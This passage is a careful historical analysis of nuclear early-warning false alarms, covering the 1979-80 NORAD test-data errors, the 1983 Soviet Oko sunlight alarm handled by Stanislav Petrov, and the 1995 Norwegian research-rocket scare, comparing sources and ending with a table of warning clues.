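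Brown was wrong when he told Carter that NORAD had eliminated the possibility of another such incident by forbidding anyone to connect the test computer without coordination and warning. Less than four months later, test data passed as real twice in two days, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On 5 March 1980, during a simulation at a west-coast radar that had not yet entered service, a computer processed one simulated missile as real. On 6 March, during a test of the satellite link, an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position and sent test data out as live. The Pentagon's head of research blamed a station at Buckley in Colorado for giving the wrong order.

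NORAD held only a missile display conference each time, and no forces reacted. On 6 March everyone involved had 72 hours' notice of the test, warning lights were on at NORAD, and the command posts were already connected by telephone. The staff recognised the error at once. In November, nobody watching the displays was expecting a test, which probably accounts for much of the difference. A week after the March errors, Hartinger assured the Air Force that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repeat of the November alarm.

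## Sunlight taken for rocket flames: Serpukhov-15, 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite system Oko reported that the United States had launched a missile, and within minutes it reported four more. The duty officer at Serpukhov-15, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He had less evidence than the American officers of November 1979, who saw within about a minute that their satellites and radars were detecting nothing. Petrov's false reports came from a satellite, and he could not check them against radar for about a quarter of an hour.

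Podvig, who worked on two of the main accounts, now thinks the incident was less dangerous than he once thought. Forden, Podvig and Postol called it "all but disastrous" in *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000), a reconstruction for an engineering magazine. In his 2025 study, Podvig writes that the danger is "somewhat exaggerated". The two accounts mostly agree about events in the bunker but differ over what might have followed.

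The 2000 article and the 2025 study also give different numbers of satellites, nine and seven respectively. Seven is probably right, because Podvig's 2002 list of launches and estimated lifetimes shows seven working that night. Nine was the number of orbital slots, which the Soviet Union did not fill until 1987.

### A view along the edge of the Earth

American early-warning satellites look straight down at the Earth, but an Oko satellite's sensors could not pick out a rocket flame against the ground. Its designers therefore gave it an almost edge-on view of the American missile fields, so that a climbing missile would soon have the black of space behind it.

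How soon depends on the angle. Suppose that, seen from the missile, the satellite is θ degrees above the horizon. The satellite's line of sight runs past the missile and dips towards the ground beyond at the same angle. It misses the Earth, whose radius is R, once the missile's height h is large enough:

h > R (1/cos θ − 1)

At 4 degrees the missile has to climb about 16 kilometres, and at 12 degrees about 140. Podvig gives 12 degrees as the approximate limit for detecting a Minuteman, the main American land-based missile, when its motor burns out. Forden writes in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that missiles stood out after rising five or ten miles (8 or 16 kilometres), which fits 4 degrees better.

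To get this view, the satellites flew elongated orbits that took them from about 600 kilometres above the Earth to 39,700 and back, twice a day. A satellite moves slowest at the top of such an orbit, so it spends most of its time high over the Northern Hemisphere. Each satellite had the right angle for only about six hours a day, so continuous coverage took at least four. A single satellite in geostationary orbit, fixed above one point on the equator, would have provided continuous coverage, but one placed to look down on the United States would have been out of sight of ground stations on Soviet territory. The early Oko satellites also lasted only about two years, too short to justify the more expensive launch to geostationary orbit.

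The edge-on view also dimmed sunlight reflected from snow or low cloud, because the light had to cross a long stretch of air to reach the satellite, and the air absorbed much of the infrared.

The satellites' designers knew that the sun could cause trouble, whereas the designers of BMEWS seem to have overlooked the moon. According to Podvig's 2002 history, they overlapped the satellites' coverage partly so that sunlight, direct or reflected off clouds, would not blind all of them at once. This overlap protects against missing a real launch, but it does not prevent a false alarm if one dazzled satellite can raise it alone, as seems to have happened in 1983.

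### Sun, cloud and Cosmos 1382

Forden and colleagues identify the satellite on watch as Cosmos 1382, then high above northern Europe. It was night below the satellite but day over the missile fields. They suggest that scattered high clouds above Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana reflected sunlight into its infrared sensors. These clouds lie above most of the air that would normally absorb such sunlight before it reached the satellite. Clouds normally scatter sunlight in every direction, but they argue that near the equinox the sun, the missile field and the satellite could line up so that clouds reflected sunlight straight at the sensors. The computer counted more launches as one cloud after another did this.

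They call this a "guess". Its best-supported part is that sunlight caused the software error. Podvig writes that a high-level commission reportedly found that the software had misprocessed the signal in difficult lighting. His source is General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile-defence forces at the time and later made the incident public, in the 1990s. A 2004 Sun Journal article based on an interview with Petrov adds that the investigators found many other faults and that computer assemblers in Moldova got the blame. Blaming the assemblers would suggest faulty hardware, but Cosmos 1382 kept working for another year.

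The clouds over Malmstrom and the mirror-like reflection were inferred from the positions of the sun and the satellite. Libak's *Nuclear War* (2004), a long newspaper interview with Petrov, also names Cosmos 1382, but the name had already been in print for four years.

The alignment can't have been quite as Forden and colleagues describe it, with a line from the satellite through Malmstrom continuing into space to meet the sun. Montana was ten hours behind Moscow, so the alarm came shortly after two in the afternoon Montana time, when the late-September sun is about 40 degrees above the southern horizon. A satellite with the edge-on view is no more than about 12 degrees above the northern horizon. The line from it through Malmstrom therefore continues below the southern horizon and misses the sun by at least 40 degrees.

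The compass directions match. The sun was about 20 degrees west of due south, and the shortest path from Montana to northern Europe starts out roughly 15 to 30 degrees east of due north. The satellite was therefore facing the sun across the missile field, and clouds look bright from that side because they scatter much of the sunlight forwards. But a level mirror would have reflected the sunlight upwards at 40 degrees, well above the satellite. For a mirror reflection to reach it, the cloud surfaces would have had to tilt by about 14 degrees or more, or the clouds would have had to be much farther north, where the sun was lower. Bright high cloud remains a good explanation, but a mirror-like reflection is doubtful.

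The article also gives the satellite's highest point as almost 32,000 kilometres, which is too low for an orbit of two circuits a day. If 32,000 kilometres was instead its height at the time of the alarm, the satellite was about three hours from its highest point and near the end of its useful viewing time.

Forden suggests that this may have been the first such alignment since Oko entered service. That is possible, but the system had been on duty since December 1982 and had passed the March equinox without a known alarm of this kind, so the time of year alone was evidently not enough to cause one.

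### The first minutes

Petrov was an engineer who knew the software well. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), which relies mainly on David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, describes him as deputy head of the department of combat algorithms. He spent most of his time fine-tuning Oko's programs and regularly took 12-hour shifts to keep up with the system. A Chatham House case study, based largely on interviews he gave, reports that he was standing in for a sick colleague that night and had been debugging the main computer for weeks.

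The alert began with a siren and a red screen showing the word "launch". In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), Petrov recalls staring at the screen for a few seconds, unable to move. The computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". About a minute later the siren sounded for a second missile, then for a third, fourth and fifth, and the message changed from "launch" to "missile strike".

The crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction, according to Podvig. If sunlight was the cause, probably nothing was broken. Chatham House adds that Petrov compared the readings with those of other Oko satellites and that they matched. A reflection does not easily explain the match, because a satellite at another angle should not have received the same one. Perhaps a second satellite detected sunlight reflected from other clouds, or perhaps Petrov was looking at a combined assessment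 that included the faulty data.

Some of the crew were watching a picture from the satellite, which had smaller telescopes for a wide view in visible and infrared light. They told Petrov that they saw no missiles. (The BBC calls them "satellite radar operators", which must be a slip, since these satellites carried telescopes.) Podvig writes that the visual check did not confirm the launches, while Chatham House writes that poor weather prevented a visual check. The operators' report was strong evidence against a launch if they had a clear picture with no flame in it, but very weak evidence if they could not see the missile field properly. Petrov told the BBC that the rules required him to go by the computer in any case.

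Soviet radars could not yet confirm or rule out an attack. Forden and colleagues estimate that the radars gave at most 15 minutes of warning, so even in a real attack they would have detected nothing for the first 15 minutes of a half-hour flight.

Accounts differ on how soon Petrov made his report. He told the news agency TASS, in an interview quoted in PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), that he called his command after two minutes. He told the BBC that he knew he was right 23 minutes later, which suggests a call about seven minutes after the first alarm. The Sun Journal says he waited another 15 minutes for the missiles to land. The radars could have begun to detect anything before he called only if that last timing is right.

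The Soviet Union also had over-the-horizon radars, which bounce signals off the upper atmosphere and were supposed to detect American launches almost at once. In principle, they could have contradicted the satellite within minutes, but according to Podvig's 2002 history, they never performed well enough to play a significant part.

Meanwhile the alarm had probably left the bunker. Podvig now thinks it went automatically all the way to the General Staff. In 2000 he and his co-authors called this only a possibility, based on Petrov's recollection that the General Staff was telephoning him for information. Forden writes that Petrov refused to pass the alarm on. The BBC article gives much the same account, then describes his call to army headquarters to report a malfunction. If the alarm did travel automatically, Petrov controlled only the assessment that went with it.

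### Why Petrov doubted the alarm

His best-known reason is the number of missiles. His superiors had told him repeatedly that an American attack would be massive, and he told interviewers that nobody starts a war with five missiles. Chatham House adds that an attack would not come from a single base.

He also distrusted the system. Of the first 13 Oko satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. The satellites carried explosives that went off if they lost contact with the ground, and this destroyed 11 of the first 31. Podvig writes that officers knew false alarms happened and still doubted the reliability of a system that had been in full service for nine months.

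In the BBC interview, Petrov describes this doubt more specifically, saying that a target had to pass 28 or 29 levels of checks and that he was not sure this was possible in the circumstances. Chatham House similarly reports that a "3" on the console, meaning the highest reliability, made him suspicious because the system should not have been able to reach it in those conditions. An ordinary watch officer would probably have found the rating convincing, but it looked wrong to Petrov because he knew roughly what the program could achieve.

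Finally, nothing confirmed the launches. The operators saw no missiles in the optical picture, and in later interviews Petrov also mentions the radars. The Times of Israel's *32 years ago, this man saved the world* (2015), an Associated Press report based on an interview at his home, states that the lack of radar confirmation influenced his decision. RFE/RL gives the same reason. But if he called within two to seven minutes, the ordinary radars could not yet have confirmed or ruled out an attack. He may have given the lack of radar confirmation more weight than it deserved, or he may have added this reason later, once the radars had detected nothing for the full half hour.

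Another consideration, according to Podvig, was that a surprise attack seemed unlikely even at such a tense time. Petrov told the Sun Journal that relations with Washington could not have been worse, but that anyone who launched such an attack "would have to be completely crazy".

### What changed between interviews

Petrov kept silent about the alarm for about ten years, so in every interview he was recalling a few minutes from long before. He consistently said he had been unsure. In 2004 he put his confidence at "not even close to 100 percent", and in 2013 and 2015 he called the odds 50-50. He also said repeatedly that his superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep the logbook that night, though he had an intercom in one hand and a telephone in the other during the alarm.

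His motives are less clear. Shuster (2017), in *Stanislav Petrov, the Russian Officer Who Averted a Nuclear War*, quotes a telephone interview from the summer of 2015 in which Petrov says he did not want to be responsible for starting a third world war. The World's *The unsung Soviet officer who averted nuclear war* (2017) reports that he told himself much the same during the alarm. Yet in the Associated Press interview, also from 2015, he says he had no time for such thoughts and had to decide how far to trust the computer. The Associated Press interview describes a technical judgement, while the other two accounts describe a refusal to take part, whatever the data showed. He could have had both motives, but only the technical judgement would show that he had recognised something odd about the signal.

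Smaller details vary too. Petrov was "not sweating" in the 2004 account, but "drenched in sweat" in the South China Morning Post's *No Hollywood ending for the man who saved the world*. The newspaper describes more than 30 computer checks as confirming the attack, whereas in the BBC interview the checks made him suspicious.

PIR Center, a Russian research organisation, takes such changes as signs of embellishment and lists three.

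- In some interviews Petrov was forbidden to use the visual operators' information, and in others it helped him decide. These are compatible, and the BBC interview contains both: the rules told him to follow the computer, and he paid attention to the operators anyway.
- Petrov described a red button at the control post that was not connected to anything. Vasily Lata, a retired general, denies that there was ever such a button. Nobody has settled this, but it has no bearing on how Petrov judged the alarm.
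- He gave several reasons for leaving the army, including his wife's health and the logbook. PIR Center asserts that the army discharged him for disclosing the incident. That is hard to believe, since the Sun Journal dates his departure to 1984 and PIR Center itself dates the first public mention, by Votintsev, to 1993.

Votintsev's account matters because it does not depend on Petrov's memory. Podvig uses it to establish that the alarm occurred, that the military leadership gave it special attention and that the commission reported to the minister of defence. Votintsev also attributed the fault to the software, whereas Petrov believed that the investigators wanted to make him a scapegoat.

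It is less certain how Votintsev treated Petrov afterwards. According to Russia Matters, Petrov recalled that Votintsev praised him at first and that hostile questions about the missing log entries followed. The Associated Press reports that Votintsev did not support him at the time. These accounts could both be true if Votintsev stopped supporting him once the investigation began. Votintsev was presumably not in the bunker, so he could not have confirmed what Petrov was thinking before he called, and Petrov's own account is the only source for it.

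### If the glint had been larger

The argument from five missiles is about American plans and does not depend on how the satellite works. It compares how likely five reported launches would be in an attack and in a false alarm:

odds of attack after the count = odds before × P(five launches if attack) / P(five launches if false alarm)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one attack in a hundred would begin with about five missiles, while half of all false alarms would show about that many. Seeing five missiles would then lower the odds of an attack, relative to a false alarm, by a factor of 50. Petrov could reason this way without knowing anything about clouds, and the reasoning was sound given what Soviet officers believed about American strategy.

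Sunlight could have produced far more than five false launches. If broken cloud had covered several missile fields, the computer might have reported hundreds. If nine in ten real attacks would produce a count that high, but only one in a hundred false alarms would, then seeing it would multiply the odds of an attack by 90, even though the satellite was making the same mistake. Petrov's best-known reason for doubting the alarm, that a real attack would involve many more than five missiles, would then have pushed him towards confirming it.

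An attack with as few as five missiles was possible. Soviet leaders worried about a decapitating strike, an attack meant to kill the leadership before it could respond, which might need far fewer missiles than an attack on the whole Soviet arsenal. But they usually feared such a strike from new American missiles in Europe, which could arrive much sooner than missiles from Montana.

His doubts about the system would still have been valid if it had reported hundreds of launches. A record of failures and a reliability rating that seems too good are reasons to distrust a report of any size. A clear optical picture without flames would have been even stronger evidence against hundreds of launches, since the operators could hardly have missed them all. These reasons concern the sensor and its software, so relying on them comes closer to recognising an unfamiliar sensor condition. Even so, Petrov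 judged only that the data were wrong. Investigators later found that sunlight was the cause. According to Shuster, the investigation took six months, after which Petrov compared the reflection to a child playing with a mirror.

He also sounded more certain than he was. The Sun Journal describes him reporting in a firm voice that there was no attack, though privately he was far from sure. He later put the odds at even. His report was correct, but his superiors could not have known how much he doubted it.

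### Would a different report have led to a launch?

The argument that the false alarm was seriously dangerous rests largely on the mood in Moscow. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard. In a speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, described the agency's "main objective" from 1981 as not missing the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. By 1983 he led the country. RFE/RL quotes Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB chief of foreign counterintelligence, on the danger that the leaders would decide to attack first. Petrov told the BBC that nobody would have contradicted him if he had reported an attack.

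This is good evidence that the leaders were afraid, but weaker evidence that they would have launched missiles because of a satellite's report. Kalugin was worried about a Soviet first strike, which is a different decision from responding to five supposed missiles already in flight.

Podvig's main argument against a launch is that Soviet leaders would normally have issued only the preliminary command and then waited for nuclear explosions. Missile units physically could not carry out a launch order until leaders issued that command. Soviet planners had considered launching on warning and rejected it, partly because their radars would detect missiles too late. They relied instead on enough weapons surviving an attack. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive, and that these could still destroy 80 American targets.

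Russian officials and retired officers agree with Podvig's conclusion, though they have more reason than he does to be reassuring. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired general, told the Associated Press that the leadership would have waited for the radars. In January 2006, when Petrov received an award at the United Nations, Russia's mission there said that no decision to use nuclear weapons could rest on a single system. *Skepticism*, a page on a website set up in Petrov's honour, reproduces the statement and doubts whether it would have applied in 1983. The doubt is reasonable, because frightened people with a few minutes left might not have followed written rules.

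Lata goes further, telling PIR Center that the satellites were still in pilot operation, outside the system used for decisions about retaliation. Podvig dates their formal acceptance to December 1982, but the two accounts may differ less than they seem to, because formal acceptance did not mean much. The military had accepted Oko for limited service in 1978, when Oko rarely had more than two working satellites. But if the alarm reached the General Staff automatically, the satellites were not completely outside the system used for decisions about retaliation.

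An earlier false alarm is better evidence than the official assurances because it shows what officers did. In January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran a training program for a visiting party official without telling his superiors. A simulated Chinese attack went out as real to every higher command post, including the General Staff's. According to Podvig, the early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact, and nobody started the procedure for retaliation. In March 1979, a computer processed calibration data for an American missile as real, but this did not set off the procedure either. Neither alarm came at a time as tense as September 1983, so they are not conclusive, but they show that a false warning could reach the top of the chain of command without leading to a launch.

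If Petrov had confirmed the attack, the commands above him would still have had to assess it, and after about 15 minutes the radars would have detected nothing. Podvig thinks they would probably have recognised the alarm as false anyway. At worst, he expects, the leaders would have issued the preliminary command, which would also have authorised a reserve command post to order a launch if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. Without real explosions, though, a launch would have required at least one more serious mistake.

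Forden is less confident about a larger false alarm, writing that the Soviet Union might have fired its missiles if the glint had produced hundreds of reported launches. Podvig's account of the procedure implies that the leaders would have waited even then. Writing together in 2000, the two men described the launch arrangements of 1983 as unclear. Podvig has since drawn much of what he writes about those arrangements from Valery Yarynich's 2003 book on nuclear command and control, which may explain why he became less alarmed.

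## A real rocket of an unfamiliar kind: Norway, 25 January 1995

On 25 January 1995, a Russian early-warning radar at Olenegorsk, on the Kola Peninsula, tracked a rocket rising from the coast of northern Norway. Norwegian and American scientists had launched it to study the northern lights, but to the radar crew it resembled a Trident, a missile that American submarines carry. Because the rocket was real, Russian officers had to find out what it was and where it was going, whereas officers in the three earlier alarms only had to satisfy themselves that there were no missiles.

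President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that the rocket had led him to use his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Many writers have since called the alarm one of the closest approaches to nuclear war, while others doubt that he opened the briefcase at all. Podvig wrote in *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*, a PONARS Eurasia memo for the tenth anniversary, that nobody had officially disclosed what followed the detection.

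### A notice without a date

The rocket was a four-stage Black Brant XII. It was 21 metres long and weighed about six tonnes, according to Higgins's article *How Boris saved the Kremlin*, published in the Independent nine days after the launch. The range on the island of Andøya had already launched more than 600 research rockets, but none this big.

On 21 December 1994, Norway's foreign ministry sent a note about the launch to the embassies in Oslo. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2005), Podvig's website, has published the text. The ministry announced that the range might launch one Black Brant XII and two small weather rockets on any morning from 15 January to 10 February, depending on scientific conditions. It listed where each stage would fall, so that ships could take care, and asked the embassies to inform their governments.

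The note does not give the rocket's size or peak height. A specialist could have worked out from the coordinates that the launch was unusual, because the fourth stage was due to land about 1,800 kilometres north of Andøya and less than 500 kilometres from the North Pole. But the ministry specifically mentioned only sailors, so an official in Moscow who read the note literally might have sent it only to the shipping authorities.

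Norway also posted a notice to pilots on the international air-traffic network. Higgins reports that on the day of the launch the Norwegians radioed the exact time and place to ships and told regional air-traffic controllers. A Russian scientist was visiting the range that day.

None of this seems to have reached the radar crew. The Washington Post journalist David Hoffman found that earlier notices had reached the crews but that this one got lost in the Russian bureaucracy (reprinted in Roberts, 1998, *NATO Expansion*, a speech to the US Senate). Podvig also considers this the most likely explanation. In 2005, however, he suggested that somebody might have registered the note without noticing the rocket's size, so that the operators expected another small one.

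In that case, the crew's experience would have misled them more than the loss of a letter did. They had seen hundreds of small rockets launched from Andøya, and this one looked different. Anatoly Sokolov, the commander of the radar forces, said soon afterwards that "we were not informed". This supports the simpler explanation that the letter was lost, although he had an obvious reason to blame somebody else.

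### Why it resembled a Trident

Olenegorsk is about 730 kilometres east of Andøya. At that distance, the curve of the Earth hides anything lower than about 40 kilometres, so the radar could not have detected the launch. *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995* (Wright, 2015) explains that the radar detected only the third and fourth stages, whose speeds and positions were very similar to those of a Trident's first and second stages. The rocket also dropped its nose cone at about the same height and speed as a Trident would.

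The Black Brant was smaller than a Trident II, but the radar's resolution was too low to show the difference. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nuclear Close Calls* (2018) describes the two as roughly the same size. That can't be right for weight, since a Trident II weighs nearly 60 tonnes, about ten times as much as a Black Brant.

According to Wright, a computer compared the radar data with a database and identified the rocket as a Trident. The operators were apparently more cautious. Nikolai Devyanin, the chief designer of the nuclear briefcase, told Hoffman that they reported an unidentified missile with an unknown destination. The two accounts are compatible if the computer selected the closest match in its database and the crew did not fully trust the result.

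Sokolov said that on an optimal trajectory the rocket could have flown 3,500 kilometres, which he gave as the distance to Moscow. His figure for the range is about right, because a rocket that can climb to 1,450 kilometres and land 1,800 kilometres away could fly roughly 3,300 on a flatter path. But Moscow is only about 1,850 kilometres from Andøya, about as far as the planned landing point in the Arctic. The rocket would have come down near Moscow on the same steep path if the scientists had pointed it south-east instead of north.

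### The danger of a single missile

Petrov had thought five missiles too few for an American attack, and one should have been even less convincing. But Soviet and American planners had long worried that an attack might begin with a single missile fired from a submarine. Its warhead would explode high above the atmosphere, blinding Russian radars to the much larger attack that followed. In some versions, the explosion also produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of radio energy that would disable electronics and communications.

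Postol (2015) argues in *How a nuclear near-miss in ’95 would be a disaster today* that the rocket exactly fitted this scenario. One stage finished burning at a height and speed typical of a Trident, and the rocket then coasted into the corridor that missiles would use between Grand Forks, North Dakota, and Moscow. The geography partly supports him, since the shortest route between those two places passes about 110 kilometres from Andøya, but at its highest point the rocket was several hundred kilometres north of that line.

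It is less clear how many people in Russia thought of this scenario while the rocket was in the air. Sokolov's remarks at the time were about the missile's type, target and range. Hoffman says only that Western officials later thought the electromagnetic pulse might have been a factor. In Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020), a collection of Western and Russian accounts, the blinding attack appears in two Russian articles from 2014 and another from 2018. The scenario explains why a lone missile could be frightening, but analysts may have applied it more readily than the radar crew did.

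### From the radar to Moscow

The rocket took off at 06:24 GMT, 9:24 a.m. in Moscow. None of the main accounts gives a clock time for what happened next in Russia.

Podvig treats the radar's detection of the rocket as known, and thinks that by all indications the system generated an alarm. Most accounts place the radar at Olenegorsk. One of the 2014 articles, from the Russian military newspaper Krasnaya Zvezda, instead credits the crew of a radar at Pechora, farther east. Both could be right, because Mikhail Kolesnikov, the chief of the General Staff, said three stations had tracked the rocket.

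Devyanin gives the most detailed account of how the alarm was passed up the chain of command. The operators knew they could be reprimanded for a false alarm, but they also remembered Mathias Rust, a young German who had flown a small plane through Soviet air defences in 1987 and landed in Red Square. A missile on that course might hit the submarine bases on the Kola Peninsula within five or six minutes, so the operators reported it. The duty general also decided it was better to pass on the alarm than to take the blame for a disaster.

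From there, Devyanin says, the warning went through the Kavkaz communications network to three nuclear briefcases, one each for Yeltsin, Kolesnikov and the defence minister, Pavel Grachev. The three men talked by telephone and followed the rocket on their terminals. Such a briefcase lets a leader give permission to fire, but the General Staff would send the launch orders.

The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History quotes another remark by Devyanin, that the duty officers worked "according to plan", as they had in dozens of drills. If so, they chose differently from Petrov, who told his superiors that he judged the alarm to be false. The duty officers reported an object they could not identify and left the judgement to others. That was reasonable, because they knew of no fault in the radar and the object might have been a missile.

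However, a weakness of Devyanin's account is that Hoffman does not explain how Devyanin knew what the operators and the general were thinking. The sequence Devyanin describes is also how the system was supposed to work, and as its designer he would have known that sequence whether or not it happened that morning.

Podvig is now confident only that information about the launch reached some command centre in Moscow. Earlier, in the PONARS Eurasia memo, he wrote that the alarm seemed to have gone all the way up the chain of command. In 2020, he told Russia Matters that it had probably reached the command centre of the early-warning army but was highly unlikely to have reached Yeltsin.

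### Ten minutes of tracking

Most estimates put the period of uncertainty at around ten minutes. Wright writes that military leaders recognised the mistake within about ten minutes. The nuclear command specialist Bruce Blair, in Frontline's American public television interview *bruce blair*, speaks of several minutes of confusion, perhaps as many as eight. Yeltsin boasted that the army knew the rocket's speed, path and landing point in less than a minute.

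The most dramatic timetable comes from Frontline's *a close call*, a short page that accompanied the same programme. According to the page, Russian commanders had five minutes left to decide, spent four of them waiting for an order to launch, and relaxed when the mysterious objects fell into the sea eight minutes after the alarm. The page cites no source for these times. Higgins gives the whole flight as 23 minutes, so the rocket cannot have landed eight minutes after an early alarm. The spent third stage might have landed by then, because the Norwegian note placed its landing point only about 460 kilometres from the range.

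The rocket's path was the best evidence that it was harmless. According to Hoffman, the fourth stage burned out 93 seconds after launch and the rocket then coasted, so a computer could project where it would land. On the figures above, it was moving north at roughly 100 kilometres a minute, so a few minutes of tracking should have shown that it was not heading for Russia. Officers at the radar station told the newspaper Izvestia in 1997 that they had quickly established this. One of them said the path led towards Spitsbergen and required "no extraordinary actions".

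The lack of any predicted impact point had reassured officers in 1960. In 1995 the computer could predict one, in the Arctic. Tracks from several radars would have made the prediction more reliable, but they could not have shown what the rocket was carrying.

The predicted landing point also could not completely rule out a blinding attack, since a warhead meant to explode in space does not need a target on the ground. A 2018 article in the Russian newspaper Nezavisimaya Gazeta says the military ruled out this danger because the missile was not approaching Russian territory, but the rocket had a direct line of sight to Moscow from its highest point, even though it was moving away. Postol writes that the military kept Yeltsin informed until the rocket had passed that point, which would have been about twelve minutes after launch. Each minute without an explosion made a blinding attack less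 likely.

The satellites offered another check. Forden writes that Russia still had continuous coverage of the missile fields in the United States, so Yeltsin's display "must have shown" that no massive attack was on its way. This is an inference from what the satellites could do, and no published record of the display supports it. The coverage itself is well supported. Podvig (2003), in *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch*, writes that Russia kept eight or nine warning satellites working until 1996.

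But these satellites could not detect missiles launched from submarines, so their usefulness depended on which follow-up attack the Russians feared. In Wright's version, the explosion would have hidden missiles launched from American soil, which the satellites could have detected. Postol describes an explosion meant to hide other Tridents that submarines in the North Atlantic had already fired. Seeing no launches from North Dakota would not have ruled that out, and he concludes that Russia had no way of knowing whether it was under attack.

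That is probably too strong. Podvig points out that a massive attack on Russia would have had to include land-based missiles. Those missiles might have come later, but each minute in which the satellites detected no launches made an attack less likely. The absence of detected launches was therefore useful evidence against a full attack, though it did not prove that the rocket was harmless.

### Yeltsin's briefcase

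Yeltsin made his announcement on 26 January, during a visit to the provincial town of Lipetsk. He said he had immediately contacted the defence minister and his generals and that they had followed the rocket "from beginning to end". He also suggested somebody might have been testing Russia, and told journalists who kept calling the army weak that it had proved itself.

This is a prompt, first-hand statement, but Yeltsin had good reason to exaggerate. The war in Chechnya was going badly, and the Moscow newspaper Kommersant suggested the next day that the rocket had given him a convenient way to remind the world of Russia's nuclear weapons. Kolesnikov made almost the same boast, directed at foreign observers who had written about Russia's military decline. Higgins reports that some Western military observers in Moscow thought Yeltsin might have invented the briefcase story.

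Other official claims from that week were wrong. Yeltsin and the military described the rocket as small and hard to detect, but it was one of the largest ever launched from Andøya and carried several transmitters. On the afternoon of the launch, the news agency Interfax, citing a military source, reported that Russian defences had shot the rocket down. It withdrew the story within about an hour. Podvig notes that Russia had no missile defences in the region that could have done this.

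He also points out that no knowledgeable, disinterested source has confirmed that anyone activated the briefcases on 25 January. Some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated the equipment to Yeltsin the following day. Podvig's source for this is a message Blair sent him in 2014, even though Blair had described the activation of the briefcase as a fact in the Frontline interview. A private message sent nearly two decades after the event, with no indication of how Blair knew, is not strong evidence either.

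Several other people, including Devyanin, say the briefcase was activated. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, wrote in 1997 that the warning automatically went all the way up to it. These accounts all came after Yeltsin's announcement and may partly depend on it, so they carry less weight than clearly independent accounts would. The early-warning forces also had a reason to encourage the story. According to Izvestia's sources, they were trying to prevent a takeover by the Strategic Missile Forces, and the rocket was a chance to show Yeltsin how useful they were.

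The briefcase may therefore have been activated during the flight, but the evidence is too weak to establish this. Yeltsin could instead have learned of the rocket by telephone and added the briefcase to the story when he spoke to reporters.

### Did Russia come close to launching?

Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called the alarm "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". EUCOM, the US military command for Europe, says on its history page that Russia almost launched a nuclear attack. In a 2013 book, the arms control specialist Joseph Cirincione wrote that Yeltsin's senior officers are believed to have told him he had to launch. No Russian account in the Russia Matters collection supports this.

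Some retellings also get easily checked facts wrong. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022) states that Russian news did not report the incident until a week later, although Interfax reported it the same day. It also says that one of Yeltsin's commanders reportedly mistook the falling stages for extra warheads, but it names neither the commander nor a source. The mistake is plausible, since a missile with several warheads also separates into several objects.

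Blair makes a more careful case that the danger was serious. Russian procedure allowed ten minutes to detect an attack, assess it and decide whether to retaliate, and confusion took up most of that time. Russia could no longer afford to keep many of its submarines at sea or its mobile missiles dispersed, so an attack could have destroyed most of its weapons where they stood. In his view, this made the country more dependent than ever on firing before enemy warheads landed. He says the strategic forces did receive orders to increase their readiness.

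He also notes that nobody sent the mobile missiles out of their garages or loaded nuclear weapons onto bombers. He would have expected both measures if leaders had been convinced that a Trident was heading for Moscow. In 1996 the former CIA director James Woolsey told Congress that Russia had gone on "some sort of" alert, short of a full strategic one. Sokov heard that the alert did not even reach the launch crews. That is hard to reconcile with the readiness orders Blair describes, unless the orders stopped at higher headquarters.

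Russian specialists mostly dismissed the danger. Vladimir Dvorkin, who then headed a military research institute, told Hoffman that he saw no danger, "none at all", because no leader would launch over a single missile. The military insisted that the system had worked as intended and stopped the alarm at the right point. The result is consistent with that claim, though officers would be expected to defend their own system. The crew reported something they could not identify, and others established that it was harmless before anyone took an irreversible step.

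Podvig, who has less reason to defend the system, reaches a similar conclusion. Even if the three leaders conferred, under the standard procedure they could at most have issued the preliminary command, and no account suggests they issued it. He told Russia Matters that the Russian system was not designed to launch anything in response to one missile, and rated the incident's seriousness "3 out of 10".

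Blair and Podvig disagree mainly about how Russia would have responded to a warning it believed. Blair says Russia relied on launching within ten minutes, which would make eight minutes of confusion dangerous even though the alarm ended well. Podvig says leaders would normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Russian soil. In that case the confusion would have mattered much less, because the rocket would have landed in the sea before anyone had to decide. Podvig's position fits the known events better, but those events happened in a calm period. Postol and Wright warn that officers might have been much less sceptical during a crisis, when a submarine-launched missile would have seemed a more likely explanation for the same radar track.

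## What told people that something was wrong, and how far their record can be trusted

In all four alarms, people either rejected the warning or found the object harmless before anyone took an irreversible step. Five kinds of clue could have helped them. The table includes some clues that were available at the time but that no one is reliably reported to have used.

| Clue | 1960, moon echoes | 1979, test data | 1983, sunlight | 1995, research rocket | Depends on |
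|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors disagree | No second sensor to ask | Satellites and radars detected nothing | Operators saw no missiles in the optical picture, though perhaps not clearly | No: several radars reportedly tracked the rocket | The signal |
| An expected output is missing | No predicted impact points | None on record | None on record | No impact point in Russia | The signal |
| The timing is wrong | Long gap between the two radar fans, too late to help | Data may have stopped after three minutes, but nobody cited this | None on record | Minutes passed without an explosion | The signal |
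| The attack is implausible | Khrushchev was in New York, but the official histories don't mention this | No particular reason to expect an attack that day | Only five missiles, from one base | One missile, in a calm period | Knowledge of the world |
| The equipment is new or unreliable | In service for less than a week, but nobody cited this | New computers, but nobody cited this | Satellites often failed, and the reliability rating looked too high | No | Knowledge of the equipment |

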